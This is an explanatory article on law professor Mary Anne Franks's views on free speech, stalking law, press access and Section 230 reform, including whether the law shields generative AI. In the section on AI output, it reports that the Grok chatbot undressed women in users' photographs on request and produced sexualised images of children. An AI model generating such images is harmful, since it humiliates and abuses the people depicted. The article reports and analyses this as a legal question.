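In December 2021, Franks rewrote the First and Second Amendments for a *Boston Globe* series in which writers proposed edits to the Constitution. She objected that people can too easily read both amendments apart from the Constitution's commitments to equality and the collective good, according to the Washington Examiner's *In Boston Globe op-ed, law professor asks for 'redo' of First Amendment* (2021).

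The present First Amendment is a list of things Congress may not do. Franks's version gives every person a right to free expression, association, peaceful assembly and petition, but the right must be consistent with other people's equal rights, and speakers are responsible for abuses. Conflicts between rights must be resolved according to the principle of equality and dignity. Her version also requires the government to respect both freedom of religion and freedom from it.

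Her version of the Second Amendment protects bodily autonomy, including the right to defend oneself against unlawful force and to make one's own reproductive decisions. It also requires the government to take reasonable measures for public health and safety, and it doesn't mention guns. In a passage quoted by the hostile website Twitchy, she argues that the right to protect one's life should not be reduced to a right to use a weapon, especially one more likely to cause injury than prevent it. Under her text a state could probably ban handguns, which the Supreme Court has not allowed states to do since 2010. The text would also have prevented the bans on most abortions that many states imposed after the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* six months later.

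The New York Sun's *The Woke Constitution* called the *Globe* series "cockamamie" and complained that Franks would dilute free speech. But the phrase about abuses is old. Pennsylvania's constitution has made speakers responsible for abusing their liberty since 1790, and many other states have similar wording. The Week's *Progressives are ready to edit the Constitution. Are conservatives ready to answer?* makes a better criticism. Franks had complained that neither amendment was a model of clarity, and the magazine replied that her versions were no improvement. "Dignity" would give judges at least as much to argue about as "the freedom of speech" does.

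### Fearless and reckless speech

Franks's second book, *Fearless Speech*, deals less with the wording of the law. In Nixon Peabody's *Professor Mary Anne Franks on privacy and the First Amendment* (2025), she dates the title to about 2018, when she was finishing the first book. The French philosopher Michel Foucault's 1983 Berkeley lectures on *parrhesia*, the ancient Greek word for frank speech, have the same English title.

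Foucault counted telling the truth as parrhesia only when the speaker risked something by it. The speaker also had to believe what he said, criticise someone more powerful, and speak out of duty when he could have kept quiet. A philosopher who tells a tyrant that his rule is unjust may lose his life, so he can qualify. A teacher explaining grammar to children does not, because he risks nothing, and neither does a king, because nobody can punish him.

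Franks distinguishes fearless speakers, who endanger themselves to tell the truth to those with power, from reckless speakers, who endanger other people. She argues that First Amendment law has mostly served reckless speakers.

One of her examples of reckless speech, according to Kirkus Reviews' review of *Fearless Speech*, is the white supremacist march in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017. The city had tried to move the rally to a larger park, but the organiser challenged that decision with help from the ACLU of Virginia, and a federal judge ruled for him. The next day a man who had joined the rally drove into a crowd of counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. The case suits Franks's argument well, but she needs to answer the judge's point that the city had withdrawn the organiser's permit and left his opponents' permits in place, which suggested that officials were choosing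 between viewpoints.

Her examples of fearless speech include the women of the #MeToo movement, who publicly accused powerful men of sexual abuse. Many of them risked their careers, and some risked defamation suits. The First Amendment limits such suits, but it doesn't stop an employer from quietly dropping an actress or cover her legal fees if she is sued.

In the book, Franks therefore asks what speech a society should promote as well as what it should protect. A newspaper chooses what to print, and a university chooses whom to hire and honour. Franks wants institutions to use that freedom to support people who take risks to criticise power, instead of judging their own principles by whether they defend the most offensive speakers. She made this case to her own profession in a 2023 article, *How Law Schools Can Fight for Fearless Speech*. Public universities have less freedom to choose,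 because they generally can't turn away a student group's speaker over his opinions, though they can decline to give him an honorary degree.

Martha Minow, a former dean of Harvard Law School, and Lee Bollinger, a former president of Columbia University, praised HBG Academic's *Fearless Speech* in comments printed on the book. Scholars who specialise in defending free speech were much less impressed.

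### Who would use the power?

Nadine Strossen, president of the ACLU from 1991 to 2008, has been one of Franks's regular opponents. They debated hate speech at the Chicago Humanities Festival in 2021, and both spoke at the National Constitution Center's First Amendment summit in 2024. Strossen's main argument, developed in her 2018 book on hate speech, is that officials tend to enforce speech laws against critics and minorities. For example, Britain banned incitement to racial hatred in 1965, and two years later a court jailed Michael Abdul Malik, a Black activist, for a speech attacking white people.

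At the Chicago debate, the moderator, Geoffrey Stone, began with critics of the First World War who were convicted under the Espionage Act of 1917, according to Third Coast Review's *Opposing Views on the First Amendment Create a Lively Discussion* (2021). Those convictions are usually cited as a warning about what governments do with power over speech. They also support Franks's argument, because the First Amendment was already in force and the Supreme Court still upheld them, including that of Eugene Debs, the socialist leader, who was sentenced to ten years for a speech. Franks answers Strossen that the amendment has done little for the people who most needed it, so they would lose less than her critics suppose.

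Vile (2025), in *Mary Anne Franks wrongly criticizes First Amendment as irrelevant to courageous speech*, says Franks treats the amendment as a ball and chain when it is a safeguard of liberty. Jacob Mchangama, a historian of free speech, rejects both her thesis and her method. Franks is right that the law has often failed dissenters, but the cases since 1960 support her critics. In 1964 the Supreme Court threw out a libel award that an Alabama official had won over a newspaper advertisement supporting Martin Luther King. In 1969 it ruled for a Ku Klux Klan leader, holding that a state may punish advocacy only when it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. In 1982 it used the same rule to protect Charles Evers, a civil rights organiser in Mississippi who had told a crowd that people who broke a boycott of white merchants would have their necks broken. A state judge had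 held the boycott's leaders liable for more than a million dollars.

Franks also answers that promoting fearless speech doesn't require the government to ban anything. This meets Strossen's objection for a newspaper or a law school, but not for the proposed First Amendment, which would let officials punish "abuses".

Her disagreement with Jonathan Turley, a colleague at George Washington, is more fundamental. They debated their books there in October 2025, at an event described in The George Washington Law Review's *Volume 94 Symposium* (2025). Turley thinks free speech is a natural right that people have whether or not it benefits democracy. On that view, it matters little which speech is fearless, because fools and bigots have the same right to speak as anyone else. Franks, by contrast, judges a system of free speech largely by whom it helps and hurts.

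### Where is the line?

Critics can also object that "fearless" and "reckless" are too vague to apply. Suppose a protester goes to prison for blocking an abortion clinic. She sincerely believes she is telling the truth, she takes a serious risk, and she thinks she has a duty to speak. A doctor who loses her job for publicly defending abortion meets the same three conditions. Franks counts advocates of abortion rights among her fearless speakers, so the difference must be that the doctor challenges power while the protester tries to control the patients going in. But the protester would say that the law and the clinic are the powerful parties and the fetus is the weak one, so people who disagree about abortion will also disagree about who is being fearless.

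#MeToo accusations are difficult for another reason. If a woman's accusation is true, she is a model of fearless speech. If it is false, she has harmed an innocent man. An institution that wants to support her has to decide which it is, often before any court has.

Franks can reply that institutions make such judgments every day. Editors decide which stories matter and prize committees decide who was brave, and nobody expects them to work from a precise definition. Her distinction is good enough for an editor, but no court could safely use it to decide whom to punish, because people need to know in advance what a criminal law forbids.

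### *Counterman v. Colorado*

When Franks argues about criminal law, she relies on more exact standards. The most important recent example is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023).

Over two years Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a singer he had never met. She didn't answer and repeatedly blocked him, but he kept opening new accounts. Some messages suggested that he was watching her, and in one he told her to die. Whalen became afraid to go out alone and cancelled performances. A jury convicted Counterman of stalking. Under the stalking law, prosecutors had to prove that his messages would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress and that they had distressed Whalen, but not that he knew how she would take them.

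The Supreme Court treated this as a case about true threats, which are serious expressions of an intent to commit violence. Calvert (2023) explains in *Counterman v. Colorado* that true threats are among the few kinds of speech the government can generally punish. The justices had to decide what prosecutors must prove about the speaker's state of mind. Franks, Mandell and colleagues (2023) supported Colorado in *Brief of First Amendment Scholars as Amici Curiae in Support of Respondent*. The state's standard required no proof that Counterman understood the effect of his words. The ACLU supported him in a brief by Hauss, Moraff and colleagues (2023).

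The Court chose a standard between the two extremes by a vote of seven to two. Prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. They don't have to show that he meant to threaten anyone. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that without some requirement like this, people would avoid lawful speech for fear that a jury would misread them. Justices Amy Coney Barrett and Clarence Thomas dissented and would have upheld Colorado's standard.

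Franks responded with an article in *Slate* headlined "The Supreme Court Just Legalized Stalking" and a longer one, *How Stalking Became Free Speech* (2023), in whose subtitle she calls the ruling part of the Court's "continuing war on women". Her strongest point is that a man who sincerely believes a stranger loves him may not notice any risk of frightening her, so the more deluded he is, the better his defence. But the *Slate* headline goes too far, because a prosecutor could still tell a new jury that Counterman kept contacting Whalen after she repeatedly blocked him. That is good evidence that he knew his messages were unwelcome and some evidence that he knew they were frightening.

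Franks's 2021 model statute also requires recklessness, though about consent rather than fear, so she had already accepted that a prosecutor should prove something about the defendant's state of mind. A standard that ignores the speaker's state of mind would have been dangerous for someone like Evers, because a hostile jury could easily have called his words a threat.

Franks has a better case against the way the Court framed the dispute. The CJLF, a legal group that sided with Colorado, pointed out that the stalking law Counterman broke did not require a credible threat. *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking*, an article in the *California Law Review*, similarly argues that the justices misunderstood the most basic fact about the case. Stalking harms people through persistence, and hundreds of messages can terrify someone even if none is a threat. Whalen also stopped performing, so protecting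 Counterman's speech meant less speech from her. Franks has complained about this kind of loss since *Unwilling Avatars*, and a rule designed only for threats gives a court little room to consider it.

### The White House and the press

On 18 September 2026, President Trump announced that he was banning CNN, MS NOW and Politico from the White House over coverage he disliked. MS NOW, Reuters and The Star TV interviewed Franks about the ban, according to George Washington University Law School. Reuters reported in its headline that analysts warned of a "chilling effect", meaning that people censor themselves for fear of punishment.

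The ban is an unusually direct test of her argument, because the remedy lay in the body of law she criticises. Jameel Jaffer, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump's Ban of CNN, MS NOW, and Politico is Doubly Unconstitutional* (2026), said the president may not punish journalists for their coverage or exclude them from the press pool, the small rotating group that follows him, because of their views. Both rules apply regardless of the reporters' courage or their employers' power. On 24 September, Judge Timothy Kelly temporarily lifted the ban, as McCudden (2026) reports in *It's more than a media ban. It's a playbook*.

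Franks's proposed First Amendment might have protected the three outlets less well than the current one. It mentions expression but not the press, and a president who calls a story fake news could describe it as an abuse for which the outlet is responsible. She would presumably reply that no fair reading of "equality and dignity" lets a president punish his critics. But the White House would still have had a much stronger argument than it has under the current text.

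Later events are more favourable to her. The outlets had won a temporary order against the president within a week. But by late October, a month later, they were back in court, saying that the White House was defying the judge's orders and still keeping them out of the Oval Office and off Air Force One, according to PBS News' *CNN, MSNOW and Politico ask court to make Trump access order permanent* (2026).

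## What does she want from internet and AI companies, and what public roles does she hold now?

CNN and the other outlets could go to court because it was the president who shut them out. Section 230 usually prevents a victim of online abuse from suing the website. In 2012 Franks wanted Congress to add an exception for discrimination, and she now wants Congress to rewrite the law's central sentence.

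### A law for Good Samaritans

Congress passed Section 230 after two early lawsuits about defamatory posts. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a post on one of its forums, because it didn't screen posts and so didn't know what they said. In 1995 a New York court held its competitor Prodigy liable because Prodigy did screen posts, which made it look like a publisher. The rulings put companies that screened posts at greater legal risk than companies that didn't.

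Section 230(c)(2) protects a service that removes offensive material in good faith, and Franks largely accepts it. Courts have built broad immunity on (c)(1), the 26-word rule about publishers and speakers. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (Franks, 2024), prepared for a House subcommittee, she argues that (c)(1) covers only defamation and similar claims, where it matters who published the words. Even for those claims, she thinks people should be able to sue a service that knew or should have known what it was carrying, as they can sue a bookshop.

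Courts rejected that reading almost immediately. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements that listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number and offered T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. A federal appeals court still ruled that AOL was immune, partly because a company that became liable on receiving a complaint would delete whatever people complained about. Most courts have followed that ruling.

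The provision's title refers to protection for "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening, and Franks uses the parable to explain her objection. In the parable, a priest and a Levite pass a wounded traveller, and a Samaritan stops to help. Franks argues that more people will attempt rescues if the law protects the Samaritan from a lawsuit over a botched rescue, but that this incentive disappears if the priest and the Levite get the same protection. She says courts have extended that protection even to passers-by "directing crowds to the bloody spectacle for a price".

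Economists call the result moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else suffers the consequences. Moderators are expensive, and abusive posts attract attention that a company can sell to advertisers. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in 2003 that immune companies could be expected to "take the do-nothing option".

The big platforms do remove a lot of abusive material. Franks and Citron acknowledged in 2020 that some had banned threats and intimate images shared without consent, after pressure from users, campaigners and advertisers. Franks's argument about incentives is strongest for sites whose visitors come for the abuse, because such pressure has little effect on those sites.

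Her account of what Congress intended is easier to dispute. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it should not protect companies that take part in illegal activity. But in 2023 they told the Supreme Court that it protects a platform's recommendations, a broader reading than hers.

### New words for (c)(1)

By 2020, Franks and Citron had come to oppose adding exceptions one at a time, because Congress is too slow to keep the list current and victims of unlisted harms get no help. They also thought the exception Congress made for sex trafficking in 2018 had backfired. It applied to sites that knowingly hosted the material, so some sites removed everything related to sex and others avoided checking what they hosted.

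Franks set out a full redraft in *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (Franks, 2021). She changed it slightly for the Senate in *Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks* (Franks, 2023) and kept the new wording in 2024.

| | Section 230 now | 2021 draft | 2023 and 2024 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What (c)(1) covers | "Information" | "Speech protected by the First Amendment" | "Speech" |
| Who supplied it | Someone else | Wholly someone else | Wholly someone else |
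| Service intentionally encourages, solicits or earns revenue from it | Not mentioned | Loses protection | Loses protection |
| Service is deliberately indifferent | Not mentioned | Loses protection if the material or conduct is unlawful | Loses protection if the speech causes harm |

She wants to replace the word "information" in Section 230 because companies have used the law to defend credit card payments, gun sales and a faulty dog leash. Under her wording, a company would have to show that a case concerned speech before it could claim immunity.

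The revenue clause is the most drastic part of the draft. Nearly every large platform earns money from advertising placed around its users' posts, so the clause, read literally, would remove immunity from nearly all of them. A court might read it more narrowly, to cover only sites that make money from the harmful post itself. But Franks wrote in 2021 that the protection should not extend to speech that a platform "creates, controls, or profits from", which suggests she meant the broader reading.

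The later wording also replaces "unlawful" with "harm." An honest bad review can harm a restaurant, so a review site that ignored the owner's complaints could lose immunity that it would keep under the 2021 wording. The site should still win the case, because honest opinion isn't defamation, but it would have to pay a lawyer to defend it.

### *Daniel v. Armslist*

Armslist.com is a marketplace for guns. In October 2012 Radcliffe Haughton used it to find a seller who wouldn't run a background check, because his estranged wife, Zina, had a restraining order that barred him from buying a gun. He killed her and two of her co-workers. Zina's daughter, Yasmeen Daniel, sued Armslist, arguing that its design helped people like Haughton, for example by letting buyers limit their searches to private sellers, who weren't legally required to run checks.

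The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled for Armslist in 2019. It held that the site's design choices were publishing decisions, so Daniel was in effect trying to make Armslist liable for the seller's advertisement. Franks filed an amicus brief supporting Daniel in that court and another asking the US Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court declined that November.

Limiting (c)(1) to speech might not have saved Daniel's suit. An advertisement for a lawful product is speech, and the First Amendment gives it some protection. Daniel could have answered that she was suing over a search tool and a gun sale, not over the words of the advertisement. Armslist would then have had to persuade a judge that the suit was about speech, which it doesn't have to do now, but it might have succeeded.

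The revenue clause would have helped Daniel more. Franks and Citron describe Armslist as profiting from such sales, and if she could show that it earned money from the listing, it would lose its immunity.

Deliberate indifference is harder to apply. Armslist probably knew nothing about Haughton. It may well have known that some people shopping there were legally barred from owning guns, but Franks doesn't say in her draft whether such general knowledge is enough. Her remarks at the April 2024 House hearing, in Miller's *Transcript* (2024), support both answers. She would withdraw immunity from companies indifferent to what they "know is harmful content", but she also said she would withdraw it from any platform that "should have knowledge" of it.

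The difference matters because of what she and Citron said about the sex trafficking exception. If a company loses its immunity only when it knows about a harm, it has a reason not to look. Removing immunity for harms it should have known about forces it to look, but also gives it more reason to delete anything doubtful.

Even without Section 230, Daniel would have had to prove that Armslist was negligent and that its negligence led to the murders. Franks would see the chance to try as a gain in itself. She values discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, because it can show the public and lawmakers how a company works even if the plaintiff loses.

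### Would platforms delete lawful speech?

Eric Goldman wants platforms to avoid discovery. He argues that Section 230 is better than the First Amendment because it ends weak cases early. A website might win on constitutional grounds after two years of litigation, but a small one can't afford that, so it will delete the post instead. Daphne Keller, a Stanford scholar and former Google lawyer, points out that companies facing copyright complaints often remove lawful material because that costs less than checking it. Duffield (2021), in *Circumventing Section 230*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, raises the same concern about product liability suits, which treat a website as a badly designed product, much as Daniel did.

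Franks first replies that the "absence of immunity is not the same thing as the presence of liability". A bystander who fails to help a robbery victim gets no Good Samaritan protection, but nobody can hold him responsible for the robbery. This is legally correct, but it doesn't fully answer Goldman's point that being sued is expensive even for companies that win.

Her next reply is that other businesses, such as carmakers and hospitals, survive being sued. She quotes Justice Elena Kagan's question about why "the tech industry gets a pass". Newspapers and broadcasters deal in speech and can be sued too. In March 2023 she gave the example of Dominion, the voting machine company, which was then suing Fox for defamation. Fox agreed to pay Dominion about $787 million the next month and still broadcasts controversial opinions.

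But Fox chooses its presenters and guests, while a large platform carries millions of posts by people it didn't choose. Franks conceded at the 2024 hearing that social media companies exist mainly to let other people speak, though she didn't think this difference justified separate rules for them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who had run a technology company for 30 years, said at the same hearing that the operators of early bulletin boards could not have checked everything. He said nobody would have hosted a bulletin board if people could have sued the operator over any defamatory post.

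Franks also repeats her old argument that unchecked harassment silences people. She and Citron cite a 2017 study by the law professor Jonathon Penney, which suggested that women would say more online if the law punished harassment. The study is useful evidence for laws against harassers but weaker evidence for suing platforms, since a company worried about lawsuits might delete what a woman had gained the confidence to post.

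The evidence from copyright and the sex trafficking law makes it likely that companies would remove some lawful speech. CCRI made the same prediction when it opposed the 48-hour removal rule in the Take It Down Act. The amount of lawful speech removed under her own proposal would depend mostly on what "deliberate indifference" means. A version limited to unlawful material that a company actually knew about would lead companies to remove much less lawful speech than the revenue clause would.

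Franks opposes letting government tell platforms what they must carry. Many Republicans would withdraw Section 230 immunity from companies that take down conservative posts. She calls this one of the worst threats to free speech to come out of the debate over the law, because a private company has its own First Amendment right to label a post, remove it or ban the person who wrote it.

### *Gonzalez v. Google*

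The Supreme Court first took up the scope of Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015, said that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. Franks filed a brief urging the justices to reject the broad reading of Section 230 that lower courts had followed since *Zeran*.

Franks thought Section 230 protects some uses of recommendation algorithms but not others. An algorithm can steer a teenager who searches for diets towards posts about eating disorders, or away from them, and she would protect a company that uses one to limit harm. She thought Google should lose the case because it had allegedly spread terrorist propaganda.

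The Court did not rule on Section 230. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, it ruled that hosting and recommending such videos did not amount to helping the terrorists commit an attack. The Gonzalez family's claim seemed to fail for the same reason, so the justices sent it back to the lower court. Franks told Congress that the Court had passed up its chance and that it was now up to legislators to act. *Taamneh* does support one of her arguments, though, because Twitter won without any immunity, under the ordinary rules about who is responsible for a crime.

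Some courts have since moved closer to her position. At the 2024 hearing, she said that TikTok should not be immune from liability for showing a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old girl who choked herself and died. That August, a federal appeals court allowed much of the family's suit to go ahead, reasoning that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech.

Congress has not adopted her wording. Pallone (2024), in *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Frank Pallone, Jr*, defended a bipartisan draft that would have ended Section 230 at the end of 2025, to force Congress to decide what was worth keeping. The law remained in force after that date. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing to mark the law's thirtieth anniversary, and an opening statement in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* repeated the traditional defence that liability for other people's posts would "predictably result in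 less online speech". Politicians in both parties dislike Section 230, but many Republicans think platforms delete too much, while many Democrats want them to delete more.

### What an AI system generates

Section 230 doesn't protect a company from claims over material that it helped to create or develop, even in part, so Franks thinks the law as written doesn't protect generative AI. At the 2024 hearing she said that if a system responds to a request with words or an image that didn't exist before, "that is your own product". She gave the same answer when the committee's chair asked about ChatGPT. But she thought courts had misread the law so often that Congress should say so explicitly.

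Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a local teacher has a criminal record. If no website ever said so, the claim came from the chatbot, and Franks's reading fits the text well. If the chatbot was repeating a false blog post, the company could argue that the blogger supplied the information. An answer that mixes invented and repeated claims will be harder for a court to classify.

The Grok scandal made this question urgent. Around the end of 2025, X users found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit ordinary photographs on request to undress the women in them. Musk blamed the users. *Undressed by Algorithm*, an article in the Yale student magazine The Politic, reports estimates of at least 1.8 million posts with sexualised images of women, and 23,000 sexualised images of children, within about two weeks.

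Franks told the magazine that a company loses its immunity if it makes "some kind of contribution or development of the content", which she thought Grok "easily" did. Wyden agrees that Section 230 doesn't cover chatbots like Grok, according to Gizmodo's *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*. Courts had not settled the question when Mike Swift (2026) wrote *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* for the legal news service MLex that January. Musk's argument is weak here because the user's photograph showed a clothed woman, and Grok added the nudity that makes the picture abusive.

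Losing immunity would not by itself make xAI liable. In January Franks told The Verge that American law on the images was "pretty murky", according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). She couldn't tell whether the images showed actual nudity. *Did Grok break the law?*, from the free speech group FIRE, warns that many of the new laws proposed in response would raise serious First Amendment problems, and asks people to look at existing law first.

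Franks accepts that laws against fakes need a different justification from laws against publishing real photographs. Publishing a real picture exposes something private, but a fake shows something that never happened, so it is closer to defamation. In 2023 she asked Congress to make harmful digital forgeries a crime, and defined them as material that would falsely appear "to a reasonable observer" to be a record of real events. This definition protects obvious satire, but it may not cover many of Grok's pictures, even though they humiliate the women in them. People often asked for these pictures in public replies on X, so anyone reading the exchange could see that they were fake.

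She is harsher about the politics, telling The Politic that the United States is "exporting abuse as a kind of business model". She accused Musk of "constantly manipulating the platform while simultaneously claiming it is neutral". By her own account, the First Amendment leaves him free to promote his own posts and ban his critics, so her complaint is that he does this while calling X neutral.

Her demands of companies go beyond the law. She told the House that a platform offering its product to Spanish speakers should employ people who know the language and culture well enough to make it safe. She also gave X as an example of deliberate indifference, because fake nude images of the singer Taylor Swift had reached about 27 million views in early 2024 before the company got them under control. Whether X was indifferent or slow depends on when it learned of the images.

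### Present roles

Franks lists most of her outside positions in a CV marked August 2024, which includes events up to March 2025. Three of them also appear in more recent sources. Her faculty profile listed two in November 2026, and an article in The Politic, which George Washington Law School's *Undressed by Algorithm* (2026) announced on 11 May, described her as president of CCRI.

| Role | Since | Latest evidence |
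|---|---|---|
| Member, American Law Institute | Not given | November 2026 |
| Affiliate fellow, Yale Information Society Project | 2019 | November 2026 |
| President, CCRI | 2018 | May 2026 |
| Faculty fellow, Center for the Defense of Academic Freedom, American Association of University Professors (AAUP) | 2024 | Early 2025 |
| Council for Responsible Social Media; co-chair of its Section 230 reform project | 2022; 2024 | Early 2025 |
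| Advisory board, Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) | 2023 | Early 2025 |
| Advisory board, Everytown Center for the Defense of Gun Safety | 2023 | Early 2025 |
| American Bar Association committee on gun violence | 2024 | Early 2025 |
| National Academies committee on displaced scientists and engineers | 2023 | Early 2025 |

Franks's curriculum vitae also lists two White House positions from the Biden administration as current. She advised the Gender Policy Council and a task force on online harassment that the council helped lead. President Trump dissolved the council on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the task force has almost certainly ended too.

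Her recorded work with technology companies consists of talks, including three at Google's headquarters between 2013 and 2015, two at Facebook events in 2014 and 2018, and one at a Microsoft meeting in Miami in 2017. She lists no post at a technology company.
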